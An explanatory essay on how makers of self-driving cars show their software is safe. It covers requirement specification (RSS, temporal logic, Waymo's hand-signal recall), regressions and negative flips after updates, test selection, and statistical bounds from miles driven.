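| Change to the example | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Lead vehicle brakes at 9 m/s² | 43.2 m |
| Response time is 1 second | 56.5 m |
| Car can brake at only 3 m/s², perhaps on a wet road | 58.8 m |
| Lead vehicle could stop instantly | 65.4 m |

A car that keeps a gap of 40.4 metres on a road where it can brake at only 3 m/s² would be about 18 metres short in the worst case, even though its software had applied the formula perfectly. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) objects to RSS mainly because a car using it needs to know how well it and the vehicle ahead can brake on the road they are on, and conditions vary enormously. If the maker assumes the worst everywhere, the car leaves such large gaps that it can hardly drive in traffic, but under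 milder assumptions the guarantee fails whenever the road is worse than expected. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognised the trade-off and wanted regulators to set the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads. This would settle what a car may assume, but the car would still have to detect when the road is wet or icy.

RSS also defines only part of good driving, mainly how to avoid causing collisions. A car could creep past a stopped school bus, keep a safe distance from everyone and still break the law that protects the children. Waymo, for example, knew of no collisions from its school bus fault. A maker therefore needs other requirements alongside RSS, which raises the problems of completeness and conflict again.

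### The officer's hand signal

On 8 May 2026, a police officer directing traffic by hand at a junction signalled an approaching Waymo car to stop, and it stopped at the line. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car. When the junction seemed clear, the car drove in and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction, according to TecnoAndroid's account of Waymo's filing, *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. Waymo filed recall 26E087 over this behaviour on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet.

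Which requirement was missing? An engineer might have written, "While an officer is signalling the car to stop, it stays stopped." Let p mean that the car detects an officer signalling it to stop, and let v be its speed. For a car already standing at the line, the requirement is:

G (p → v = 0)

The arrow means "if, then". Judging by the published account, the car in the crash would meet the requirement, because it stood still for as long as it could see the officer's signal. When the traffic hid the officer, p became false, and the requirement no longer applied.

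People understand that an officer's instruction lasts after the officer disappears behind a lorry. To capture this, the engineer needs another operator, W, which means that one thing holds until another happens, or for ever if it never does. With r for "someone releases the car", the requirement becomes:

G (p → (v = 0 W r))

Under this version the car fails, as it should. The difficulty now is deciding what r includes. It should include the officer waving the car on, but officers sometimes walk away when the traffic lights start working again, and a car that waits for a wave would then block the junction. If r also includes the officer leaving, the car has to distinguish an officer who has left from one who is hidden, and for the first few seconds the two can look the same to its sensors.

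Waymo's explanation fits this reading. Its analysis found that the system did not sufficiently maintain the officer's instruction while the officer was temporarily out of view, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, which also reported that this was the only collision Waymo had connected with the fault. But the explanation is consistent with two kinds of failure that ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, treats separately. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) describes them as a specification insufficiency, in which the requirements are incomplete or wrong, and a performance insufficiency, in which the system lacks the technical ability to do what it should. Waymo may never have required its cars to remember an officer's signal once the officer was out of view, in which case the release could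 have passed every test. Or it may have required this and built software that didn't do it reliably, in which case the tests were too weak to expose the failure.

A metamorphic test could have caught the fault in either case. Testers would run the scene once with a clear view of the officer and once with a lorry passing between the officer and the car, and the car should wait both times. They wouldn't need a written requirement about hidden officers, but they would need to think of adding the lorry.

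Remembering the signal may not have been the only missing requirement. The other vehicle came from behind a large obstruction, and one of the five RSS rules is to be careful where visibility is limited. A requirement to edge forward slowly past such an obstruction might have prevented the collision even if the car had wrongly set off. But it would not have made the car obey the officer, and police directing traffic need vehicles to follow their signals even when disobeying would not cause a crash.

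Waymo began sending out the repair in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash. TecnoAndroid reported that the case became public so late partly because Waymo and NHTSA had been discussing how the cars should handle manual traffic control. So they seem to have still been discussing the goal while engineers were changing the software.

There are many similar cases. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan asks what the car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer, or if police direct it onto a highway where it isn't allowed to drive. Hogan sees driving as social behaviour as much as rule-following, and expects Waymo to solve these cases one by one as its cars meet them. Waymo will probably solve many of them this way, which means that some requirements will be written only after a car has made a mistake on a public road.

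### Absence of unreasonable risk

Safety standards deal with this by setting an overall goal above the individual requirements. They define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 26262, the main standard for failures in vehicle electronics, defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts", as Loba and colleagues quote it. Under this definition, some risk will remain, and society decides how much is too much.

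In the usual technical definition, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and a maker can estimate both. Deciding whether that risk is unreasonable requires a standard of comparison. According to Nolte and colleagues, the United Nations and European Union rules for approving automated vehicles both treat risk as unreasonable when it is higher than with a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. This standard usefully rules out a comparison with the average driver, whose record includes drunk and distracted driving. But people still have to agree on what a competent and careful driver would do, which is much the same question as what is "reasonable and prudent".

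They also have to agree on whether to judge safety by comparison at all. Nolte and colleagues distinguish a relative idea of safety, in which a low enough risk is acceptable, from an absolute one, in which no risk is acceptable. Engineers generally use the relative idea, while people tend to mean the absolute one in everyday speech. Waymo and Austin's school district differed in roughly this way, since Waymo compared its cars with human drivers and the district wanted a guarantee.

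Developers also have to decide which harms to include. Nolte and colleagues would widen harm beyond injury and damage to cover violations of other things people value, such as mobility and legality. Passing an empty school bus with its stop arm out may endanger nobody, but many people would still object to a company whose cars did it regularly. A car that stopped whenever the situation was unclear might injure fewer people but be useless as transport. No calculation can determine the right way to weigh these harms against each other.

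Even if everyone agreed to count only deaths, a total would leave out who bears the risk. Suppose an update halved deaths in crashes with a fleet's cars, but more cyclists died than before. The total would show a clear improvement, but cyclists could reasonably object. Whether their objection should stop the release is a moral question that the maker's engineers have no special authority to answer.

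## Regressions: how a change in one part alters behaviour elsewhere

A maker that sends out an update already has a release on the road and usually plenty of evidence about how it drives. Repeating all the work behind that evidence every few weeks would be slow and expensive. But the maker can't conclude that the new version is safe just because the old one was and the change is small.

This argument assumes that a small change in the code causes only a small change in how the car drives, and that the effects stay in the part the engineers changed. It also assumes that the old version was safe, since the new one will probably inherit any fault that nobody found. Engineers who check the result with an average score must also assume that a better average means no new failures.

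### Regressions and older defects

To call a failure a regression, engineers need results from both the old and new versions in the same situation. If the old version fails too, the update didn't cause the defect.

Whether a defect is a regression or was already in the old version affects what the maker does next. Going back to the old version removes a regression but not an older defect. The maker can also narrow the search for a regression's cause to whatever changed between the two versions.

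Outsiders often can't tell whether a fault is a regression or a long-standing defect. Zoox's recall over heavy smoke covered software on the road since 23 April 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). The start date suggests that something changed in April, but the fault is a regression only if Zoox's earlier software coped with such smoke, and the description of the defect doesn't establish that. An earlier Zoox recall, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090*, followed events that included a robotaxi turning right too widely and partly entering the opposing lane. That fault looks more like a long-standing defect, because the recall covered all software from before 19 December 2025. Zoox could check in either case by running the same scene through older versions of its software.

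A failed test isn't always a regression. If engineers decide that a car should follow the vehicle ahead at 10 metres instead of 20, a test that still requires 20 metres will fail, and they should change the test.

### Small changes with large effects

A small code change can have little effect on average and still reverse what the car does at a particular junction. Suppose a planner scores each option and picks the one with the lowest score. At one junction, waiting scores 5.0 and pulling out scores 5.2, so the car waits. An engineer then adjusts the calculation in a way that lowers the score for pulling out by 4 per cent, to 4.99, and the car pulls out. At most junctions the scores are further apart, so the car does what it did before.

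In the simulation study *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026) changed one setting of a lane-keeping controller so that it planned 7 steps ahead instead of 30. The new controller failed 25 of the 91 lane-keeping tests, all of which the old one had passed.

An update can also affect parts of the software that nobody meant to change. In October 2021, Tesla was preparing version 10.3 of FSD Beta, an early form of its driver-assistance software. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, posted that internal testers had found a "regression in some left turns at traffic lights" (Teixeira and Jin, 2021). Tesla delayed the release by a day and sent it out late on Saturday 23 October. By the next morning, drivers were reporting false collision warnings and cars that braked for no reason.

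NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), which Tesla submitted, traces the fault to the connection between two computer chips, far from the braking software. The chips could lose contact when the car woke from a standby mode in which one of them sleeps. The neural networks that process video on that chip then ran less consistently and sometimes calculated a negative velocity for other vehicles, which could trigger a warning or emergency braking. Testers whose cars were already awake would not have come across the fault.

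Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that hadn't installed it. On the others, it switched off the warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored an earlier software version, or did both. By Sunday evening its engineers could reproduce the fault at will. They tested a fix overnight and began sending it out on Monday. When Tesla filed the recall report on 29 October, all but 17 of the 11,704 affected cars had the fix or a later version, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

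In Waymo's August 2025 release, new predictions led an older, unchanged feature to move cars past stopped school buses. Conventional cars have the same problem. Bombarda and colleagues mention a recent Jeep update that made vehicles lose drive power.

### Fewer failures, but different ones

Suppose engineers run the old and new versions through the same 10,000 scenarios. The old version fails 100 and the new one fails 80, but the old version passed 30 of those 80.

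| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 9,870 | 30 |
| Old version fails | 50 | 50 |

If an update repairs 50 of the 100 scenarios that used to fail and breaks 30 that used to pass, the failure rate across 10,000 scenarios falls from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent. An engineer who sees only these totals knows that there are 20 fewer failures, but not how many scenarios the update broke, which could be any number from 0 to 80.

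Researchers in machine learning call the 30 cases "negative flips". Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the negative flip rate as their share of all cases, here 30 / 10,000, or 0.3 per cent. They also compared it with the rate to expect if the two versions' failures had nothing to do with each other:

relative rate = negative flip rate / ((1 − old failure rate) × new failure rate)

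In the example this is 0.003 / (0.99 × 0.008), or about 0.38. Two unrelated versions with these failure rates would produce about 79 regressions, so 30 is well below the number expected by chance. The new version has kept much, but not all, of what the old one could do.

Whether an update that repairs 50 scenarios and breaks 30 others is worthwhile depends on which scenarios they are. If the repairs are to clumsy parking and the new failures are near children, the new version is probably worse. Some scenarios are also more common on the road than others, so the 30 failures may matter more or less than the 50 repairs even when the possible harm is the same.

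### Why retraining breaks things that worked

Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image-recognition network that differed only in the random values at the start of training. Both copies classified 78.3 per cent of the test images correctly, but they gave different answers on 10.4 per cent. If one copy was right on half of those images and the other copy was right on the rest, replacing one with the other would produce negative flips (correct answers that become wrong) on 5.2 per cent of the test images without changing average accuracy.

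Training searches for network values that make the average error small. Many sets of values do this about equally well but produce errors on different images. Yan and colleagues also found that starting from the old network's values instead of random ones doesn't remove these differences.

Keeping the old network would avoid regressions but also rule out any improvement. Yan and colleagues tried a compromise called focal distillation, which penalises the new network during training for departing from the old network's outputs, with an extra penalty on images that the old network classified correctly. This cut negative flips (images that the old network classified correctly but the new one does not) from 6.44 to 2.35 per cent of all images, while the new network's error rate rose slightly, from 30.29 to 30.47 per cent. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks cut negative flips further, to 1.70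 per cent, but required about 16 times as much computing, which would be hard to fit on a car's computer.

Teaching a network new categories makes regressions more likely. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, explain that adding categories leaves less room between them, so an image that used to fall clearly inside one category may now be near its edge or beyond it. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, an ordinary update produced negative flips (images the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong) on 9.15 per cent of the images from old categories. The best of the eight methods they compared reduced this to 6.02 per cent. By the same mechanism, a car that learns to recognise electric scooters might start to miss some cyclists.

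A mislabelled image doesn't necessarily change how a car drives, so tests of driving are more informative. *Aligning Multi-Trajectory Supervision with Policy Optimization for VLA Driving* (2026) describes retraining a driving model on difficult scenes. On a fixed test set, the retrained model passed 93 scenes it had previously failed, but failed 20 it had previously passed.

*ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) is a more detailed study of two learned planners. The planners take a list of objects as input, so the study leaves out perception. Li and colleagues retrained each planner on seven groups of recorded scenes, one group after another, much as a maker might with new driving logs, and tested it in simulated scenarios along the way. For one of the planners, PlanTF, the average update changed the pass-or-fail result in 26 to 29 per cent of the scenarios outside the group it was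 learning from, but the overall pass rate in those scenarios fell by only 0.6 to 6 percentage points. Li and colleagues also tracked PlanTF's results on earlier groups as training moved on to later ones. Across 12 such series, 233 results changed, but the average barely moved because PlanTF lost 116 passes and gained 117.

Production planners would probably change less. PlanTF passed only 32 of 56 scenarios before any update, so it may have been close to failing many of those it passed. Chance also played a part, since two runs that differed only in their random seed gave different results on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios. But a maker releases the result of one run, including any regressions that arose by chance.

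The results also depended on the measure and the old version used for comparison. Six of the 12 final versions of PlanTF looked better than the original planner when judged by how far their planned paths were from a human driver's path, but all 12 scored worse when they drove in simulation. The researchers could detect no loss when they compared the final versions with how PlanTF had driven each group of scenes just after learning it, because most of the loss had already happened by then. A maker should therefore compare each candidate with the release on the road, not just with the latest experimental version.

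Keeping old examples in the training data can greatly reduce regressions. In one series with the other planner, Li and colleagues retrained only some small added parts, and the planner then failed 28 of the 48 scenarios it had originally passed. When they mixed in stored examples from the earlier groups, it failed only one of them. On a larger set of scenarios, though, this version scored slightly below the original.

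### Tracing what a change can affect

Before testing an update, engineers can do a change impact analysis to try to work out what the update could affect. They list the parts that changed, trace which other parts use their outputs, and mark every requirement and test connected with any of them. If a program has clear boundaries between its parts, they may be able to skip most of the tests.

In driving software, planning uses nearly everything that prediction produces, so a change to prediction can affect nearly all of planning. Jiang, Sun and Zheng (2025), in *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems*, reviewed 122 studies and concluded that traditional regression testing assumes that effects stay local, which isn't true of autonomous systems.

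Much of the evidence for these methods also comes from simpler changes than engineers make in practice. *Scenario-Based Test Reduction and Prioritization for Multi-Module Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) used Apollo, a driving system whose code is public. It inserted artificial faults into one file at a time, and none into the neural networks. It didn't use the real changes in Apollo's history because most of them affected several modules.

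In 2015, D. Sculley and other engineers at Google described the difficulty with learned systems as "changing anything changes everything". A network learns to use its inputs in combination, so changing one can alter how it uses the rest. Even correcting an error can do harm. Suppose perception always reports cyclists as 20 centimetres closer than they are, and a learned planner has adapted to this by passing them at a reported distance of 1.3 metres, which is really 1.5 metres. If engineers correct perception but leave the planner as it is, the car will pass cyclists at a true distance of 1.3 metres.

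Training the whole driving chain together as one network would avoid that mismatch. But it would also remove most of what impact analysis needs, because there would be no separate parts to trace a change between. Before testing, engineers would have to assume that the update could affect anything the car does.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, recognised that engineers may be unable to trace changes in learned components back to requirements. They suggested compensating with more testing after each change, including regression tests, and with a staged rollout. This is reasonable advice, but it gives testers more work just when they can no longer use impact analysis to decide what to skip.

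Vöst and Wagner (2016), in *Keeping Continuous Deliveries Safe*, argued that engineers should update the safety analysis, which sets out what could go wrong, with every change to the software. They proposed storing it alongside the code, generating tests from it automatically and running those tests on every build. The build could then fail if a developer changed a safety-relevant part without updating the analysis. They had not yet tried this. They worried that developers might guess at the safety effects of their changes, and thought that occasional full reviews would still be necessary.

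### Choosing which tests to run

Regression testing means running existing tests again on a new version to check that the update hasn't broken anything. When there isn't time to run them all, engineers can prioritise by running the tests most likely to fail first, or select only the tests that seem relevant to the change. Prioritising carries little risk as long as every test runs eventually, but selecting is riskier because a skipped test might have revealed a new fault.

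Bombarda and colleagues, who include engineers at General Motors, developed a method called CRISP that does both. It uses robustness values, which measure how close a drive came to breaking a requirement. Engineers compute these values once, on the old version. After an update, they first run the tests that the old version came closest to failing. This might work because a small change is most likely to reverse a result that was already close, as with the planner at the junction.

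They tried it on a simulated driver-assistance system with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a safe distance, and lane keeping. They combined seven vehicles, from city cars to a pickup truck, with 22 driving scenarios, 12 of them copied from real roads. This gave 224 tests, 133 for cruise control and 91 for lane keeping. The car had to stay at least 20 metres behind the vehicle ahead and within one metre of the centre of its lane. The old version passed every test, so any failure to meet these requirements after an update was a regression.

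The paper gives the running time of the full set as 59 hours, but its figures for the two components, about 15 hours and 9.5 hours, add up to only about 24.5. The reported time savings are relative to these smaller figures.

CRISP selects tests by comparing the robustness values of the seven vehicles in each scenario. If the values are within a set threshold of each other, engineers run only the vehicle with the lowest value and use its result for the other six. Otherwise they run all seven. On a copy of the Pacific Coast Highway, for example, the values differed by 0.94, so with a threshold of 5 the pickup truck would represent every vehicle. A higher threshold saves more time but groups less similar vehicles together.

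The five updates were artificial, and some were designed to cripple the car. The table shows the failures CRISP missed at the threshold that saved the most time. A failure counts as found if either its own test or the test representing it failed.

| Update | Tests that failed | Tests run before the first failure appeared | Failures missed | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control can use only 10% of its braking force | 46 of 133 | 3 | 7 | about 4 hours |
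| Following distance cut from 20 m to 10 m, and braking reduced | 23 of 133 | 9 | 1 | about 4 hours |
| Lane keeping can use only 10% of its steering | 33 of 91 | 1 | 6 | about 3 hours |
| Lane keeping plans 7 steps ahead instead of 30 | 25 of 91 | 1 | 17 | about 3 hours |
| Lane keeping uses only a tenth of the measured curve ahead | 7 of 91 | 1 | 0 | about 3 hours |

CRISP did fairly well at ordering tests. It needed 3 tests on average to reach the first failure, compared with about 5.3 for a random order. A rival method, which starts with tests where the old version's outputs jumped suddenly, needed 1.6. But CRISP was better at finding all the failures early, averaging 0.74 on a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.69 for the rival and 0.49 for random order.

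The results for selecting tests were more mixed. When CRISP saved the most time, about 3.3 hours per update, it found 78.8 per cent of the failures on average. A low threshold saved time without missing any failures in the cruise-control updates, but no threshold achieved this for the lane-keeping updates taken together.

All five updates would still have been stopped, because each failed at least one of the selected tests. But engineers would then have to repair them without knowing about every failure. With the shorter planning horizon, for example, they would know about 8 of the 25 failures, and fixing those 8 might leave some of the other 17 in place.

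Bombarda and colleagues concluded that CRISP works best when the tests that were close to failing before the update are still the ones most at risk after it, and when different vehicles behave similarly in the same scenario. Engineers can check the second condition on the old version, but they can't know whether the first holds until they have tested the new one. Selecting tests this way therefore partly assumes that the update hasn't changed the driving very much, which is what the tests are meant to establish. Engineers could check that assumption by running a random sample of the tests they left out.

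Retrained networks, which none of the five updates involved, are probably a harder case, because attempts to predict negative flips have had limited success. Yan and colleagues found that networks tended to be uncertain about the images that flipped, but couldn't clearly separate those images from the rest. Ricci and colleagues note that even images a network classified with high confidence can flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports a similar difficulty for language models. After a driving network is retrained, it makes sense to start with the cases it was uncertain about, but there is little basis for skipping the others.

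### How optional updates multiply the work

Owners of private cars can sometimes decline an update, which leaves different combinations of software on the road. The CRISP study had three versions of cruise control and four of lane keeping, counting the originals. That makes 12 combinations, 11 of them new. Running a 59-hour set of tests on all 11 would take 649 hours, or 27 days. If owners can accept or decline each update separately, the number of combinations doubles with every update, so 10 updates give 1,024 combinations. Engineers may also have to repeat the tests for each vehicle model.

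Testing each update separately isn't enough, because two updates that are safe on their own can be dangerous together. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 20 metres behind a vehicle moving at the same speed. Both can brake at 8 m/s², and the car takes 0.4 seconds to respond. If the vehicle ahead brakes fully, the car needs a gap of 8 metres, the distance it covers while responding. One update cuts the gap to 10 metres, which is still enough. Another limits the car's braking to 6 m/s², which raises the gap it needs to about 16.3 metres, still less than the original 20. A car with both updates needs about 16.3 metres but has only 10, so it hits the vehicle ahead.

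A robotaxi company has less of this problem because it owns its cars and can put the same complete release on all of them. It may still have several generations of hardware, and two releases on the road during a staged rollout. Tesla's customers own cars of different models and ages. The recall of FSD Beta 10.3, for example, covered four models built between 2017 and 2021. Musk wrote at the time that the beta was public because "it is impossible to test all hardware configs in all conditions" internally. Customers found the braking fault within a day, when their cars braked unexpectedly.

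## Evidence from miles driven

Regression tests cover only situations that somebody thought to record or describe, and public roads contain others, so makers often argue that their software is safe because it has driven N miles without serious harm. This argument holds only if the same software drove all N miles, the miles included the conditions it will meet later, and N is large enough.

### The zero-failure bound

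Let r be the unknown average number of serious failures per mile. If failures happen independently and r stays constant, the chance of driving N miles without any is e^(−rN). A high r makes a clean record unlikely. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set that chance to 5 per cent:

e^(−rN) = 0.05

rN = ln 20 ≈ 3

r ≈ 3 / N

If a car drives N miles without a failure, a statistician can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/N per mile. At any higher rate, the car would have had a better than 95 per cent chance of failing at least once. The 95 per cent describes the method, which sets the bound too low at most one time in 20, rather than the probability that a particular car is safe.

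Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made the best-known use of this bound in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars did no worse, a fleet would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the 3 in the calculation would rise to about 4.7 and the distance to about 435 million miles. *Certified Control* (2021) compared the 275 million miles with the 20 million that Waymo had driven by then.

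Some systems would need an impractical amount of testing. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered software on which lives depend, such as an airliner's flight controls, where the target may be one failure in a billion hours. By the zero-failure bound, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with a thousand copies running continuously. Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to reduce the testing. One was to extrapolate from how quickly failures became rarer as programmers fixed faults, but it still required far too much testing.

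The other approach was to run several separately written programs together and multiply their failure probabilities. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 hours, they should fail together once in 100 million hours, but only if their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli argued that nobody could confirm independence by experiment at such low failure rates. A car with cameras and lidar raises the same difficulty, since thick smoke can blind both at once.

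Mileage targets of this kind also assume that events are independent and that the expected number of failures is proportional to distance, as Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. A hundred cars passing the same confusing junction on the same afternoon, for example, are closer to one trial than to a hundred. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, showed how an assessor can account for doubt about independence in the calculation. Betschinske and colleagues also reviewed ways to reduce the driving required, for driver assistance as well as full automation. They found that all had substantial shortcomings and that none could fully replace road testing.

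### The miles of a single release

NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in October 2025. At that rate, a release in wide use for seven weeks covers 14 million miles. If nobody dies, the upper bound on its death rate is 3 / 14 million, or about 21 deaths per 100 million miles. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) gives a rate of 1.10 for all American traffic in 2025, and its *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. So a release nearly 20 times as deadly as ordinary traffic could plausibly go seven weeks without a death.

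The national rate isn't quite the right comparison, because it includes freeways and country roads and counts deaths rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), provides a closer one. Its data include 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in four areas where Waymo operated, excluding freeways. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, twice the national rate of deaths. Showing that the release matches this rate would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash, still almost ten times what it had driven.

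Waymo's fleet has since grown, and by March 2026 it was driving over four million miles a week, enough to cover Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in about 16 months. That distance looked out of reach in 2016 but is now practical for a large fleet, though only if the maker doesn't change the software during those 16 months. Waymo replaced its August 2025 release after about two months.

Whether a release has had "no deaths" depends on which crashes are counted. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit him, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. If the Waymo was running the August release and the count includes fatal crashes regardless of fault, the upper bound on the death rate for 14 million miles rises from 21 to about 34 per 100 million miles.

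### Counting encounters

For a fault that appears only beside school buses, encounters with school buses are a better unit than miles. The rule of 3/N still applies, with N as the number of encounters.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a release handles 300 stopped school buses without a mistake. Its failure rate is then below 3/300, or 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If the fleet meets 3,000 stopped buses a week, a failure rate of 1 per cent means 30 violations a week. To bring the bound down to one violation a week, the release would have to handle 9,000 buses in a row without a mistake. Those encounters would also need to happen in varied places, since 9,000 at the same few bus stops would reveal little about other streets.

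The value of the miles as evidence also depends on the time of year. If the whole fleet ran a release from mid-June to early August, it could drive well over ten million miles and meet hardly any school buses. Those miles would be evidence of how the release handles summer traffic, but they would provide almost no evidence of how it handles the first morning of term.

### What a partial rollout can detect

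Suppose a staged rollout begins with a tenth of a fleet that drives two million miles a week. In one week those cars drive 200,000 miles. By the same reasoning as before, they have a 95 per cent chance of encountering a fault if it occurs every 67,000 miles or more often.

Waymo linked 12 traffic tickets over roughly 14 million miles to its school bus fault, or about 0.86 per million miles. The cars probably made other mistakes that they were not ticketed for. The table compares this rate with Waymo's published crash rates for its driverless cars, averaged over all releases to June 2026.

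| Event | Rate per million miles | Expected in 200,000 miles | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault occurring every 67,000 miles | 15 | 3 | 95% |
| Ticketed school bus violation from the August 2025 fault | 0.86 | 0.17 | 16% |
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 0.13 | 13% |
| Crash in which an airbag inflates | 0.29 | 0.06 | 6% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.2% |

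A week-long trial on a tenth of the fleet would therefore have missed the ticketed school bus violations about five times out of six. The trial would have had to run for more than four months to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. Doubling the fleet's weekly mileage would halve that time.

A single injury crash in that week would also be only weak evidence that something was wrong, because a release that doubled the crash rate would raise the chance of at least one from 13 to 24 per cent. For a reliable answer, the maker needs about 15 million miles on the new version, in which it should expect 10 injury crashes at the usual rate. If it treats 16 or more as a warning, it will raise a false alarm about one time in 20 and detect a doubling about five times in six. A tenth of the fleet would need around 75 weeks to drive that far.

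Short partial rollouts are much better at catching frequent faults than rare ones. Tesla's customers noticed the false braking in FSD Beta 10.3 within a day. A maker can also compare how often the updated cars and the rest of the fleet have near misses or brake hard in the same cities and weather. These events are far more common than injuries, so a small rollout can detect more problems this way, as long as the events become more common when the danger does. They might not if the fault is that cars pass stopped school buses, which might cause neither hard braking nor near misses.

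### Whether the old version's miles count

No release is in use long enough to provide its own evidence about rare harm. Its miles cannot simply be added to those of earlier versions, according to Bloomfield and colleagues in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), because testing supports a claim about reliability only if the tests used the same version of the software.

Engineers have looked for ways to transfer some of the evidence from one software version to the next. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) fits trends to how often human drivers took over during 51 months of Waymo's testing, which included many software updates. Such a trend describes a series of versions, and the next version can still be worse than the last. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore conclude that each version needs some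 road testing of its own.

Another approach is to run the new software through recordings of the old software's difficult moments. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reported 47 collisions and minor contacts from 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, most of them driven in 2019 with a trained operator on board. Of the 47, 18 happened on the road and 29 came from simulations of what the car would have done if the operator hadn't taken over. Schwall and colleagues ran these simulations with the version that was on the car at the time, so their results mainly describe the software of 2019. They could have used the latest version, but considered that potentially misleading because it had already benefited from lessons learned in the same events. It should therefore do better on those events than on new ones.

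The most careful treatment of the problem is *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020), which considers an old system with a long record and a new one that people believe to be better. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a prior, a distribution of belief over possible failure rates, and updates it as evidence arrives. The result depends on the prior, and few assessors could defend every detail of one. Littlewood and colleagues ask the assessor for only two beliefs, then find the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the worst result. The method is called conservative Bayesian inference because it uses this worst case.

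The assessor has to state:

- how confident they are that the new system is no worse than the old one (c);
- how much they doubt (α) that the old system's probability of failure, each time it has to act, is at or below some value p.

Before any testing, the worst-case expected probability that the new system fails is

1 − (c − α)(1 − p)

provided that c is greater than α. Otherwise it is 1, and the old record earns no credit at all. With p = 0.001, α = 1 per cent and c = 90 per cent, the formula gives 0.11, which is dreadful for a replacement that the assessor is 90 per cent sure is no worse. The worst-case prior puts all the remaining doubt on a system that fails every time.

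A little testing makes that possibility implausible. After 10 runs without a failure, the worst case falls from 0.11 to 0.005, and after 1,000 it is 0.00104. More testing never brings it below 0.001, because the assessor claimed no better than that for the old system. To get a lower figure, the assessor has to say more about the old system. They could state a complete distribution of belief about its failure probability, which the method was meant to avoid, or add a belief that it might have no faults at all. That belief may be defensible for a simple safety device in a nuclear plant, but it is hard to defend for software that drives through a city.

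To see how much credit this could give a driving release, take a mile as the unit. Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent sure that the old version caused no more than 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, and the new version then drives 14 million miles without a death. Their formula gives these results:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Worst-case expected deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
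| 50% | 3.2 |
| 90% | 1.4 |
| 99% | 1.2 |

These are averages over the remaining doubt, so they aren't directly comparable with the 95 per cent bound of 21. They are still remarkably good for seven weeks of driving, but almost entirely because of the belief about the old version. Establishing that belief from mileage alone would take about 420 million miles on the old version without a death. No release has driven that far, so the confidence has to come from other evidence, such as the design or earlier analysis. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) found that prior knowledge helps a great deal when the design justifies strong expectations of safety, but noted that machine learning rules out most of the established ways of justifying them.

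Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one. This seemingly cautious shortcut can be too optimistic even when the new system is certainly no worse. Suppose the old system is equally likely to be perfect or to fail 10 per cent of the time. If it passes 100 tests, the bad case is practically ruled out, and its expected failure probability falls to about 3 in a million. Now suppose that engineers reduce the failure rate in the bad case to 1 per cent. The new system is at least as good in either case, but any remaining fault is harder to find, because a system that fails 1 per cent of the time has a fair chance of passing 100 tests. After the same clean record, the new system's expected failure probability is about 3 in a thousand.

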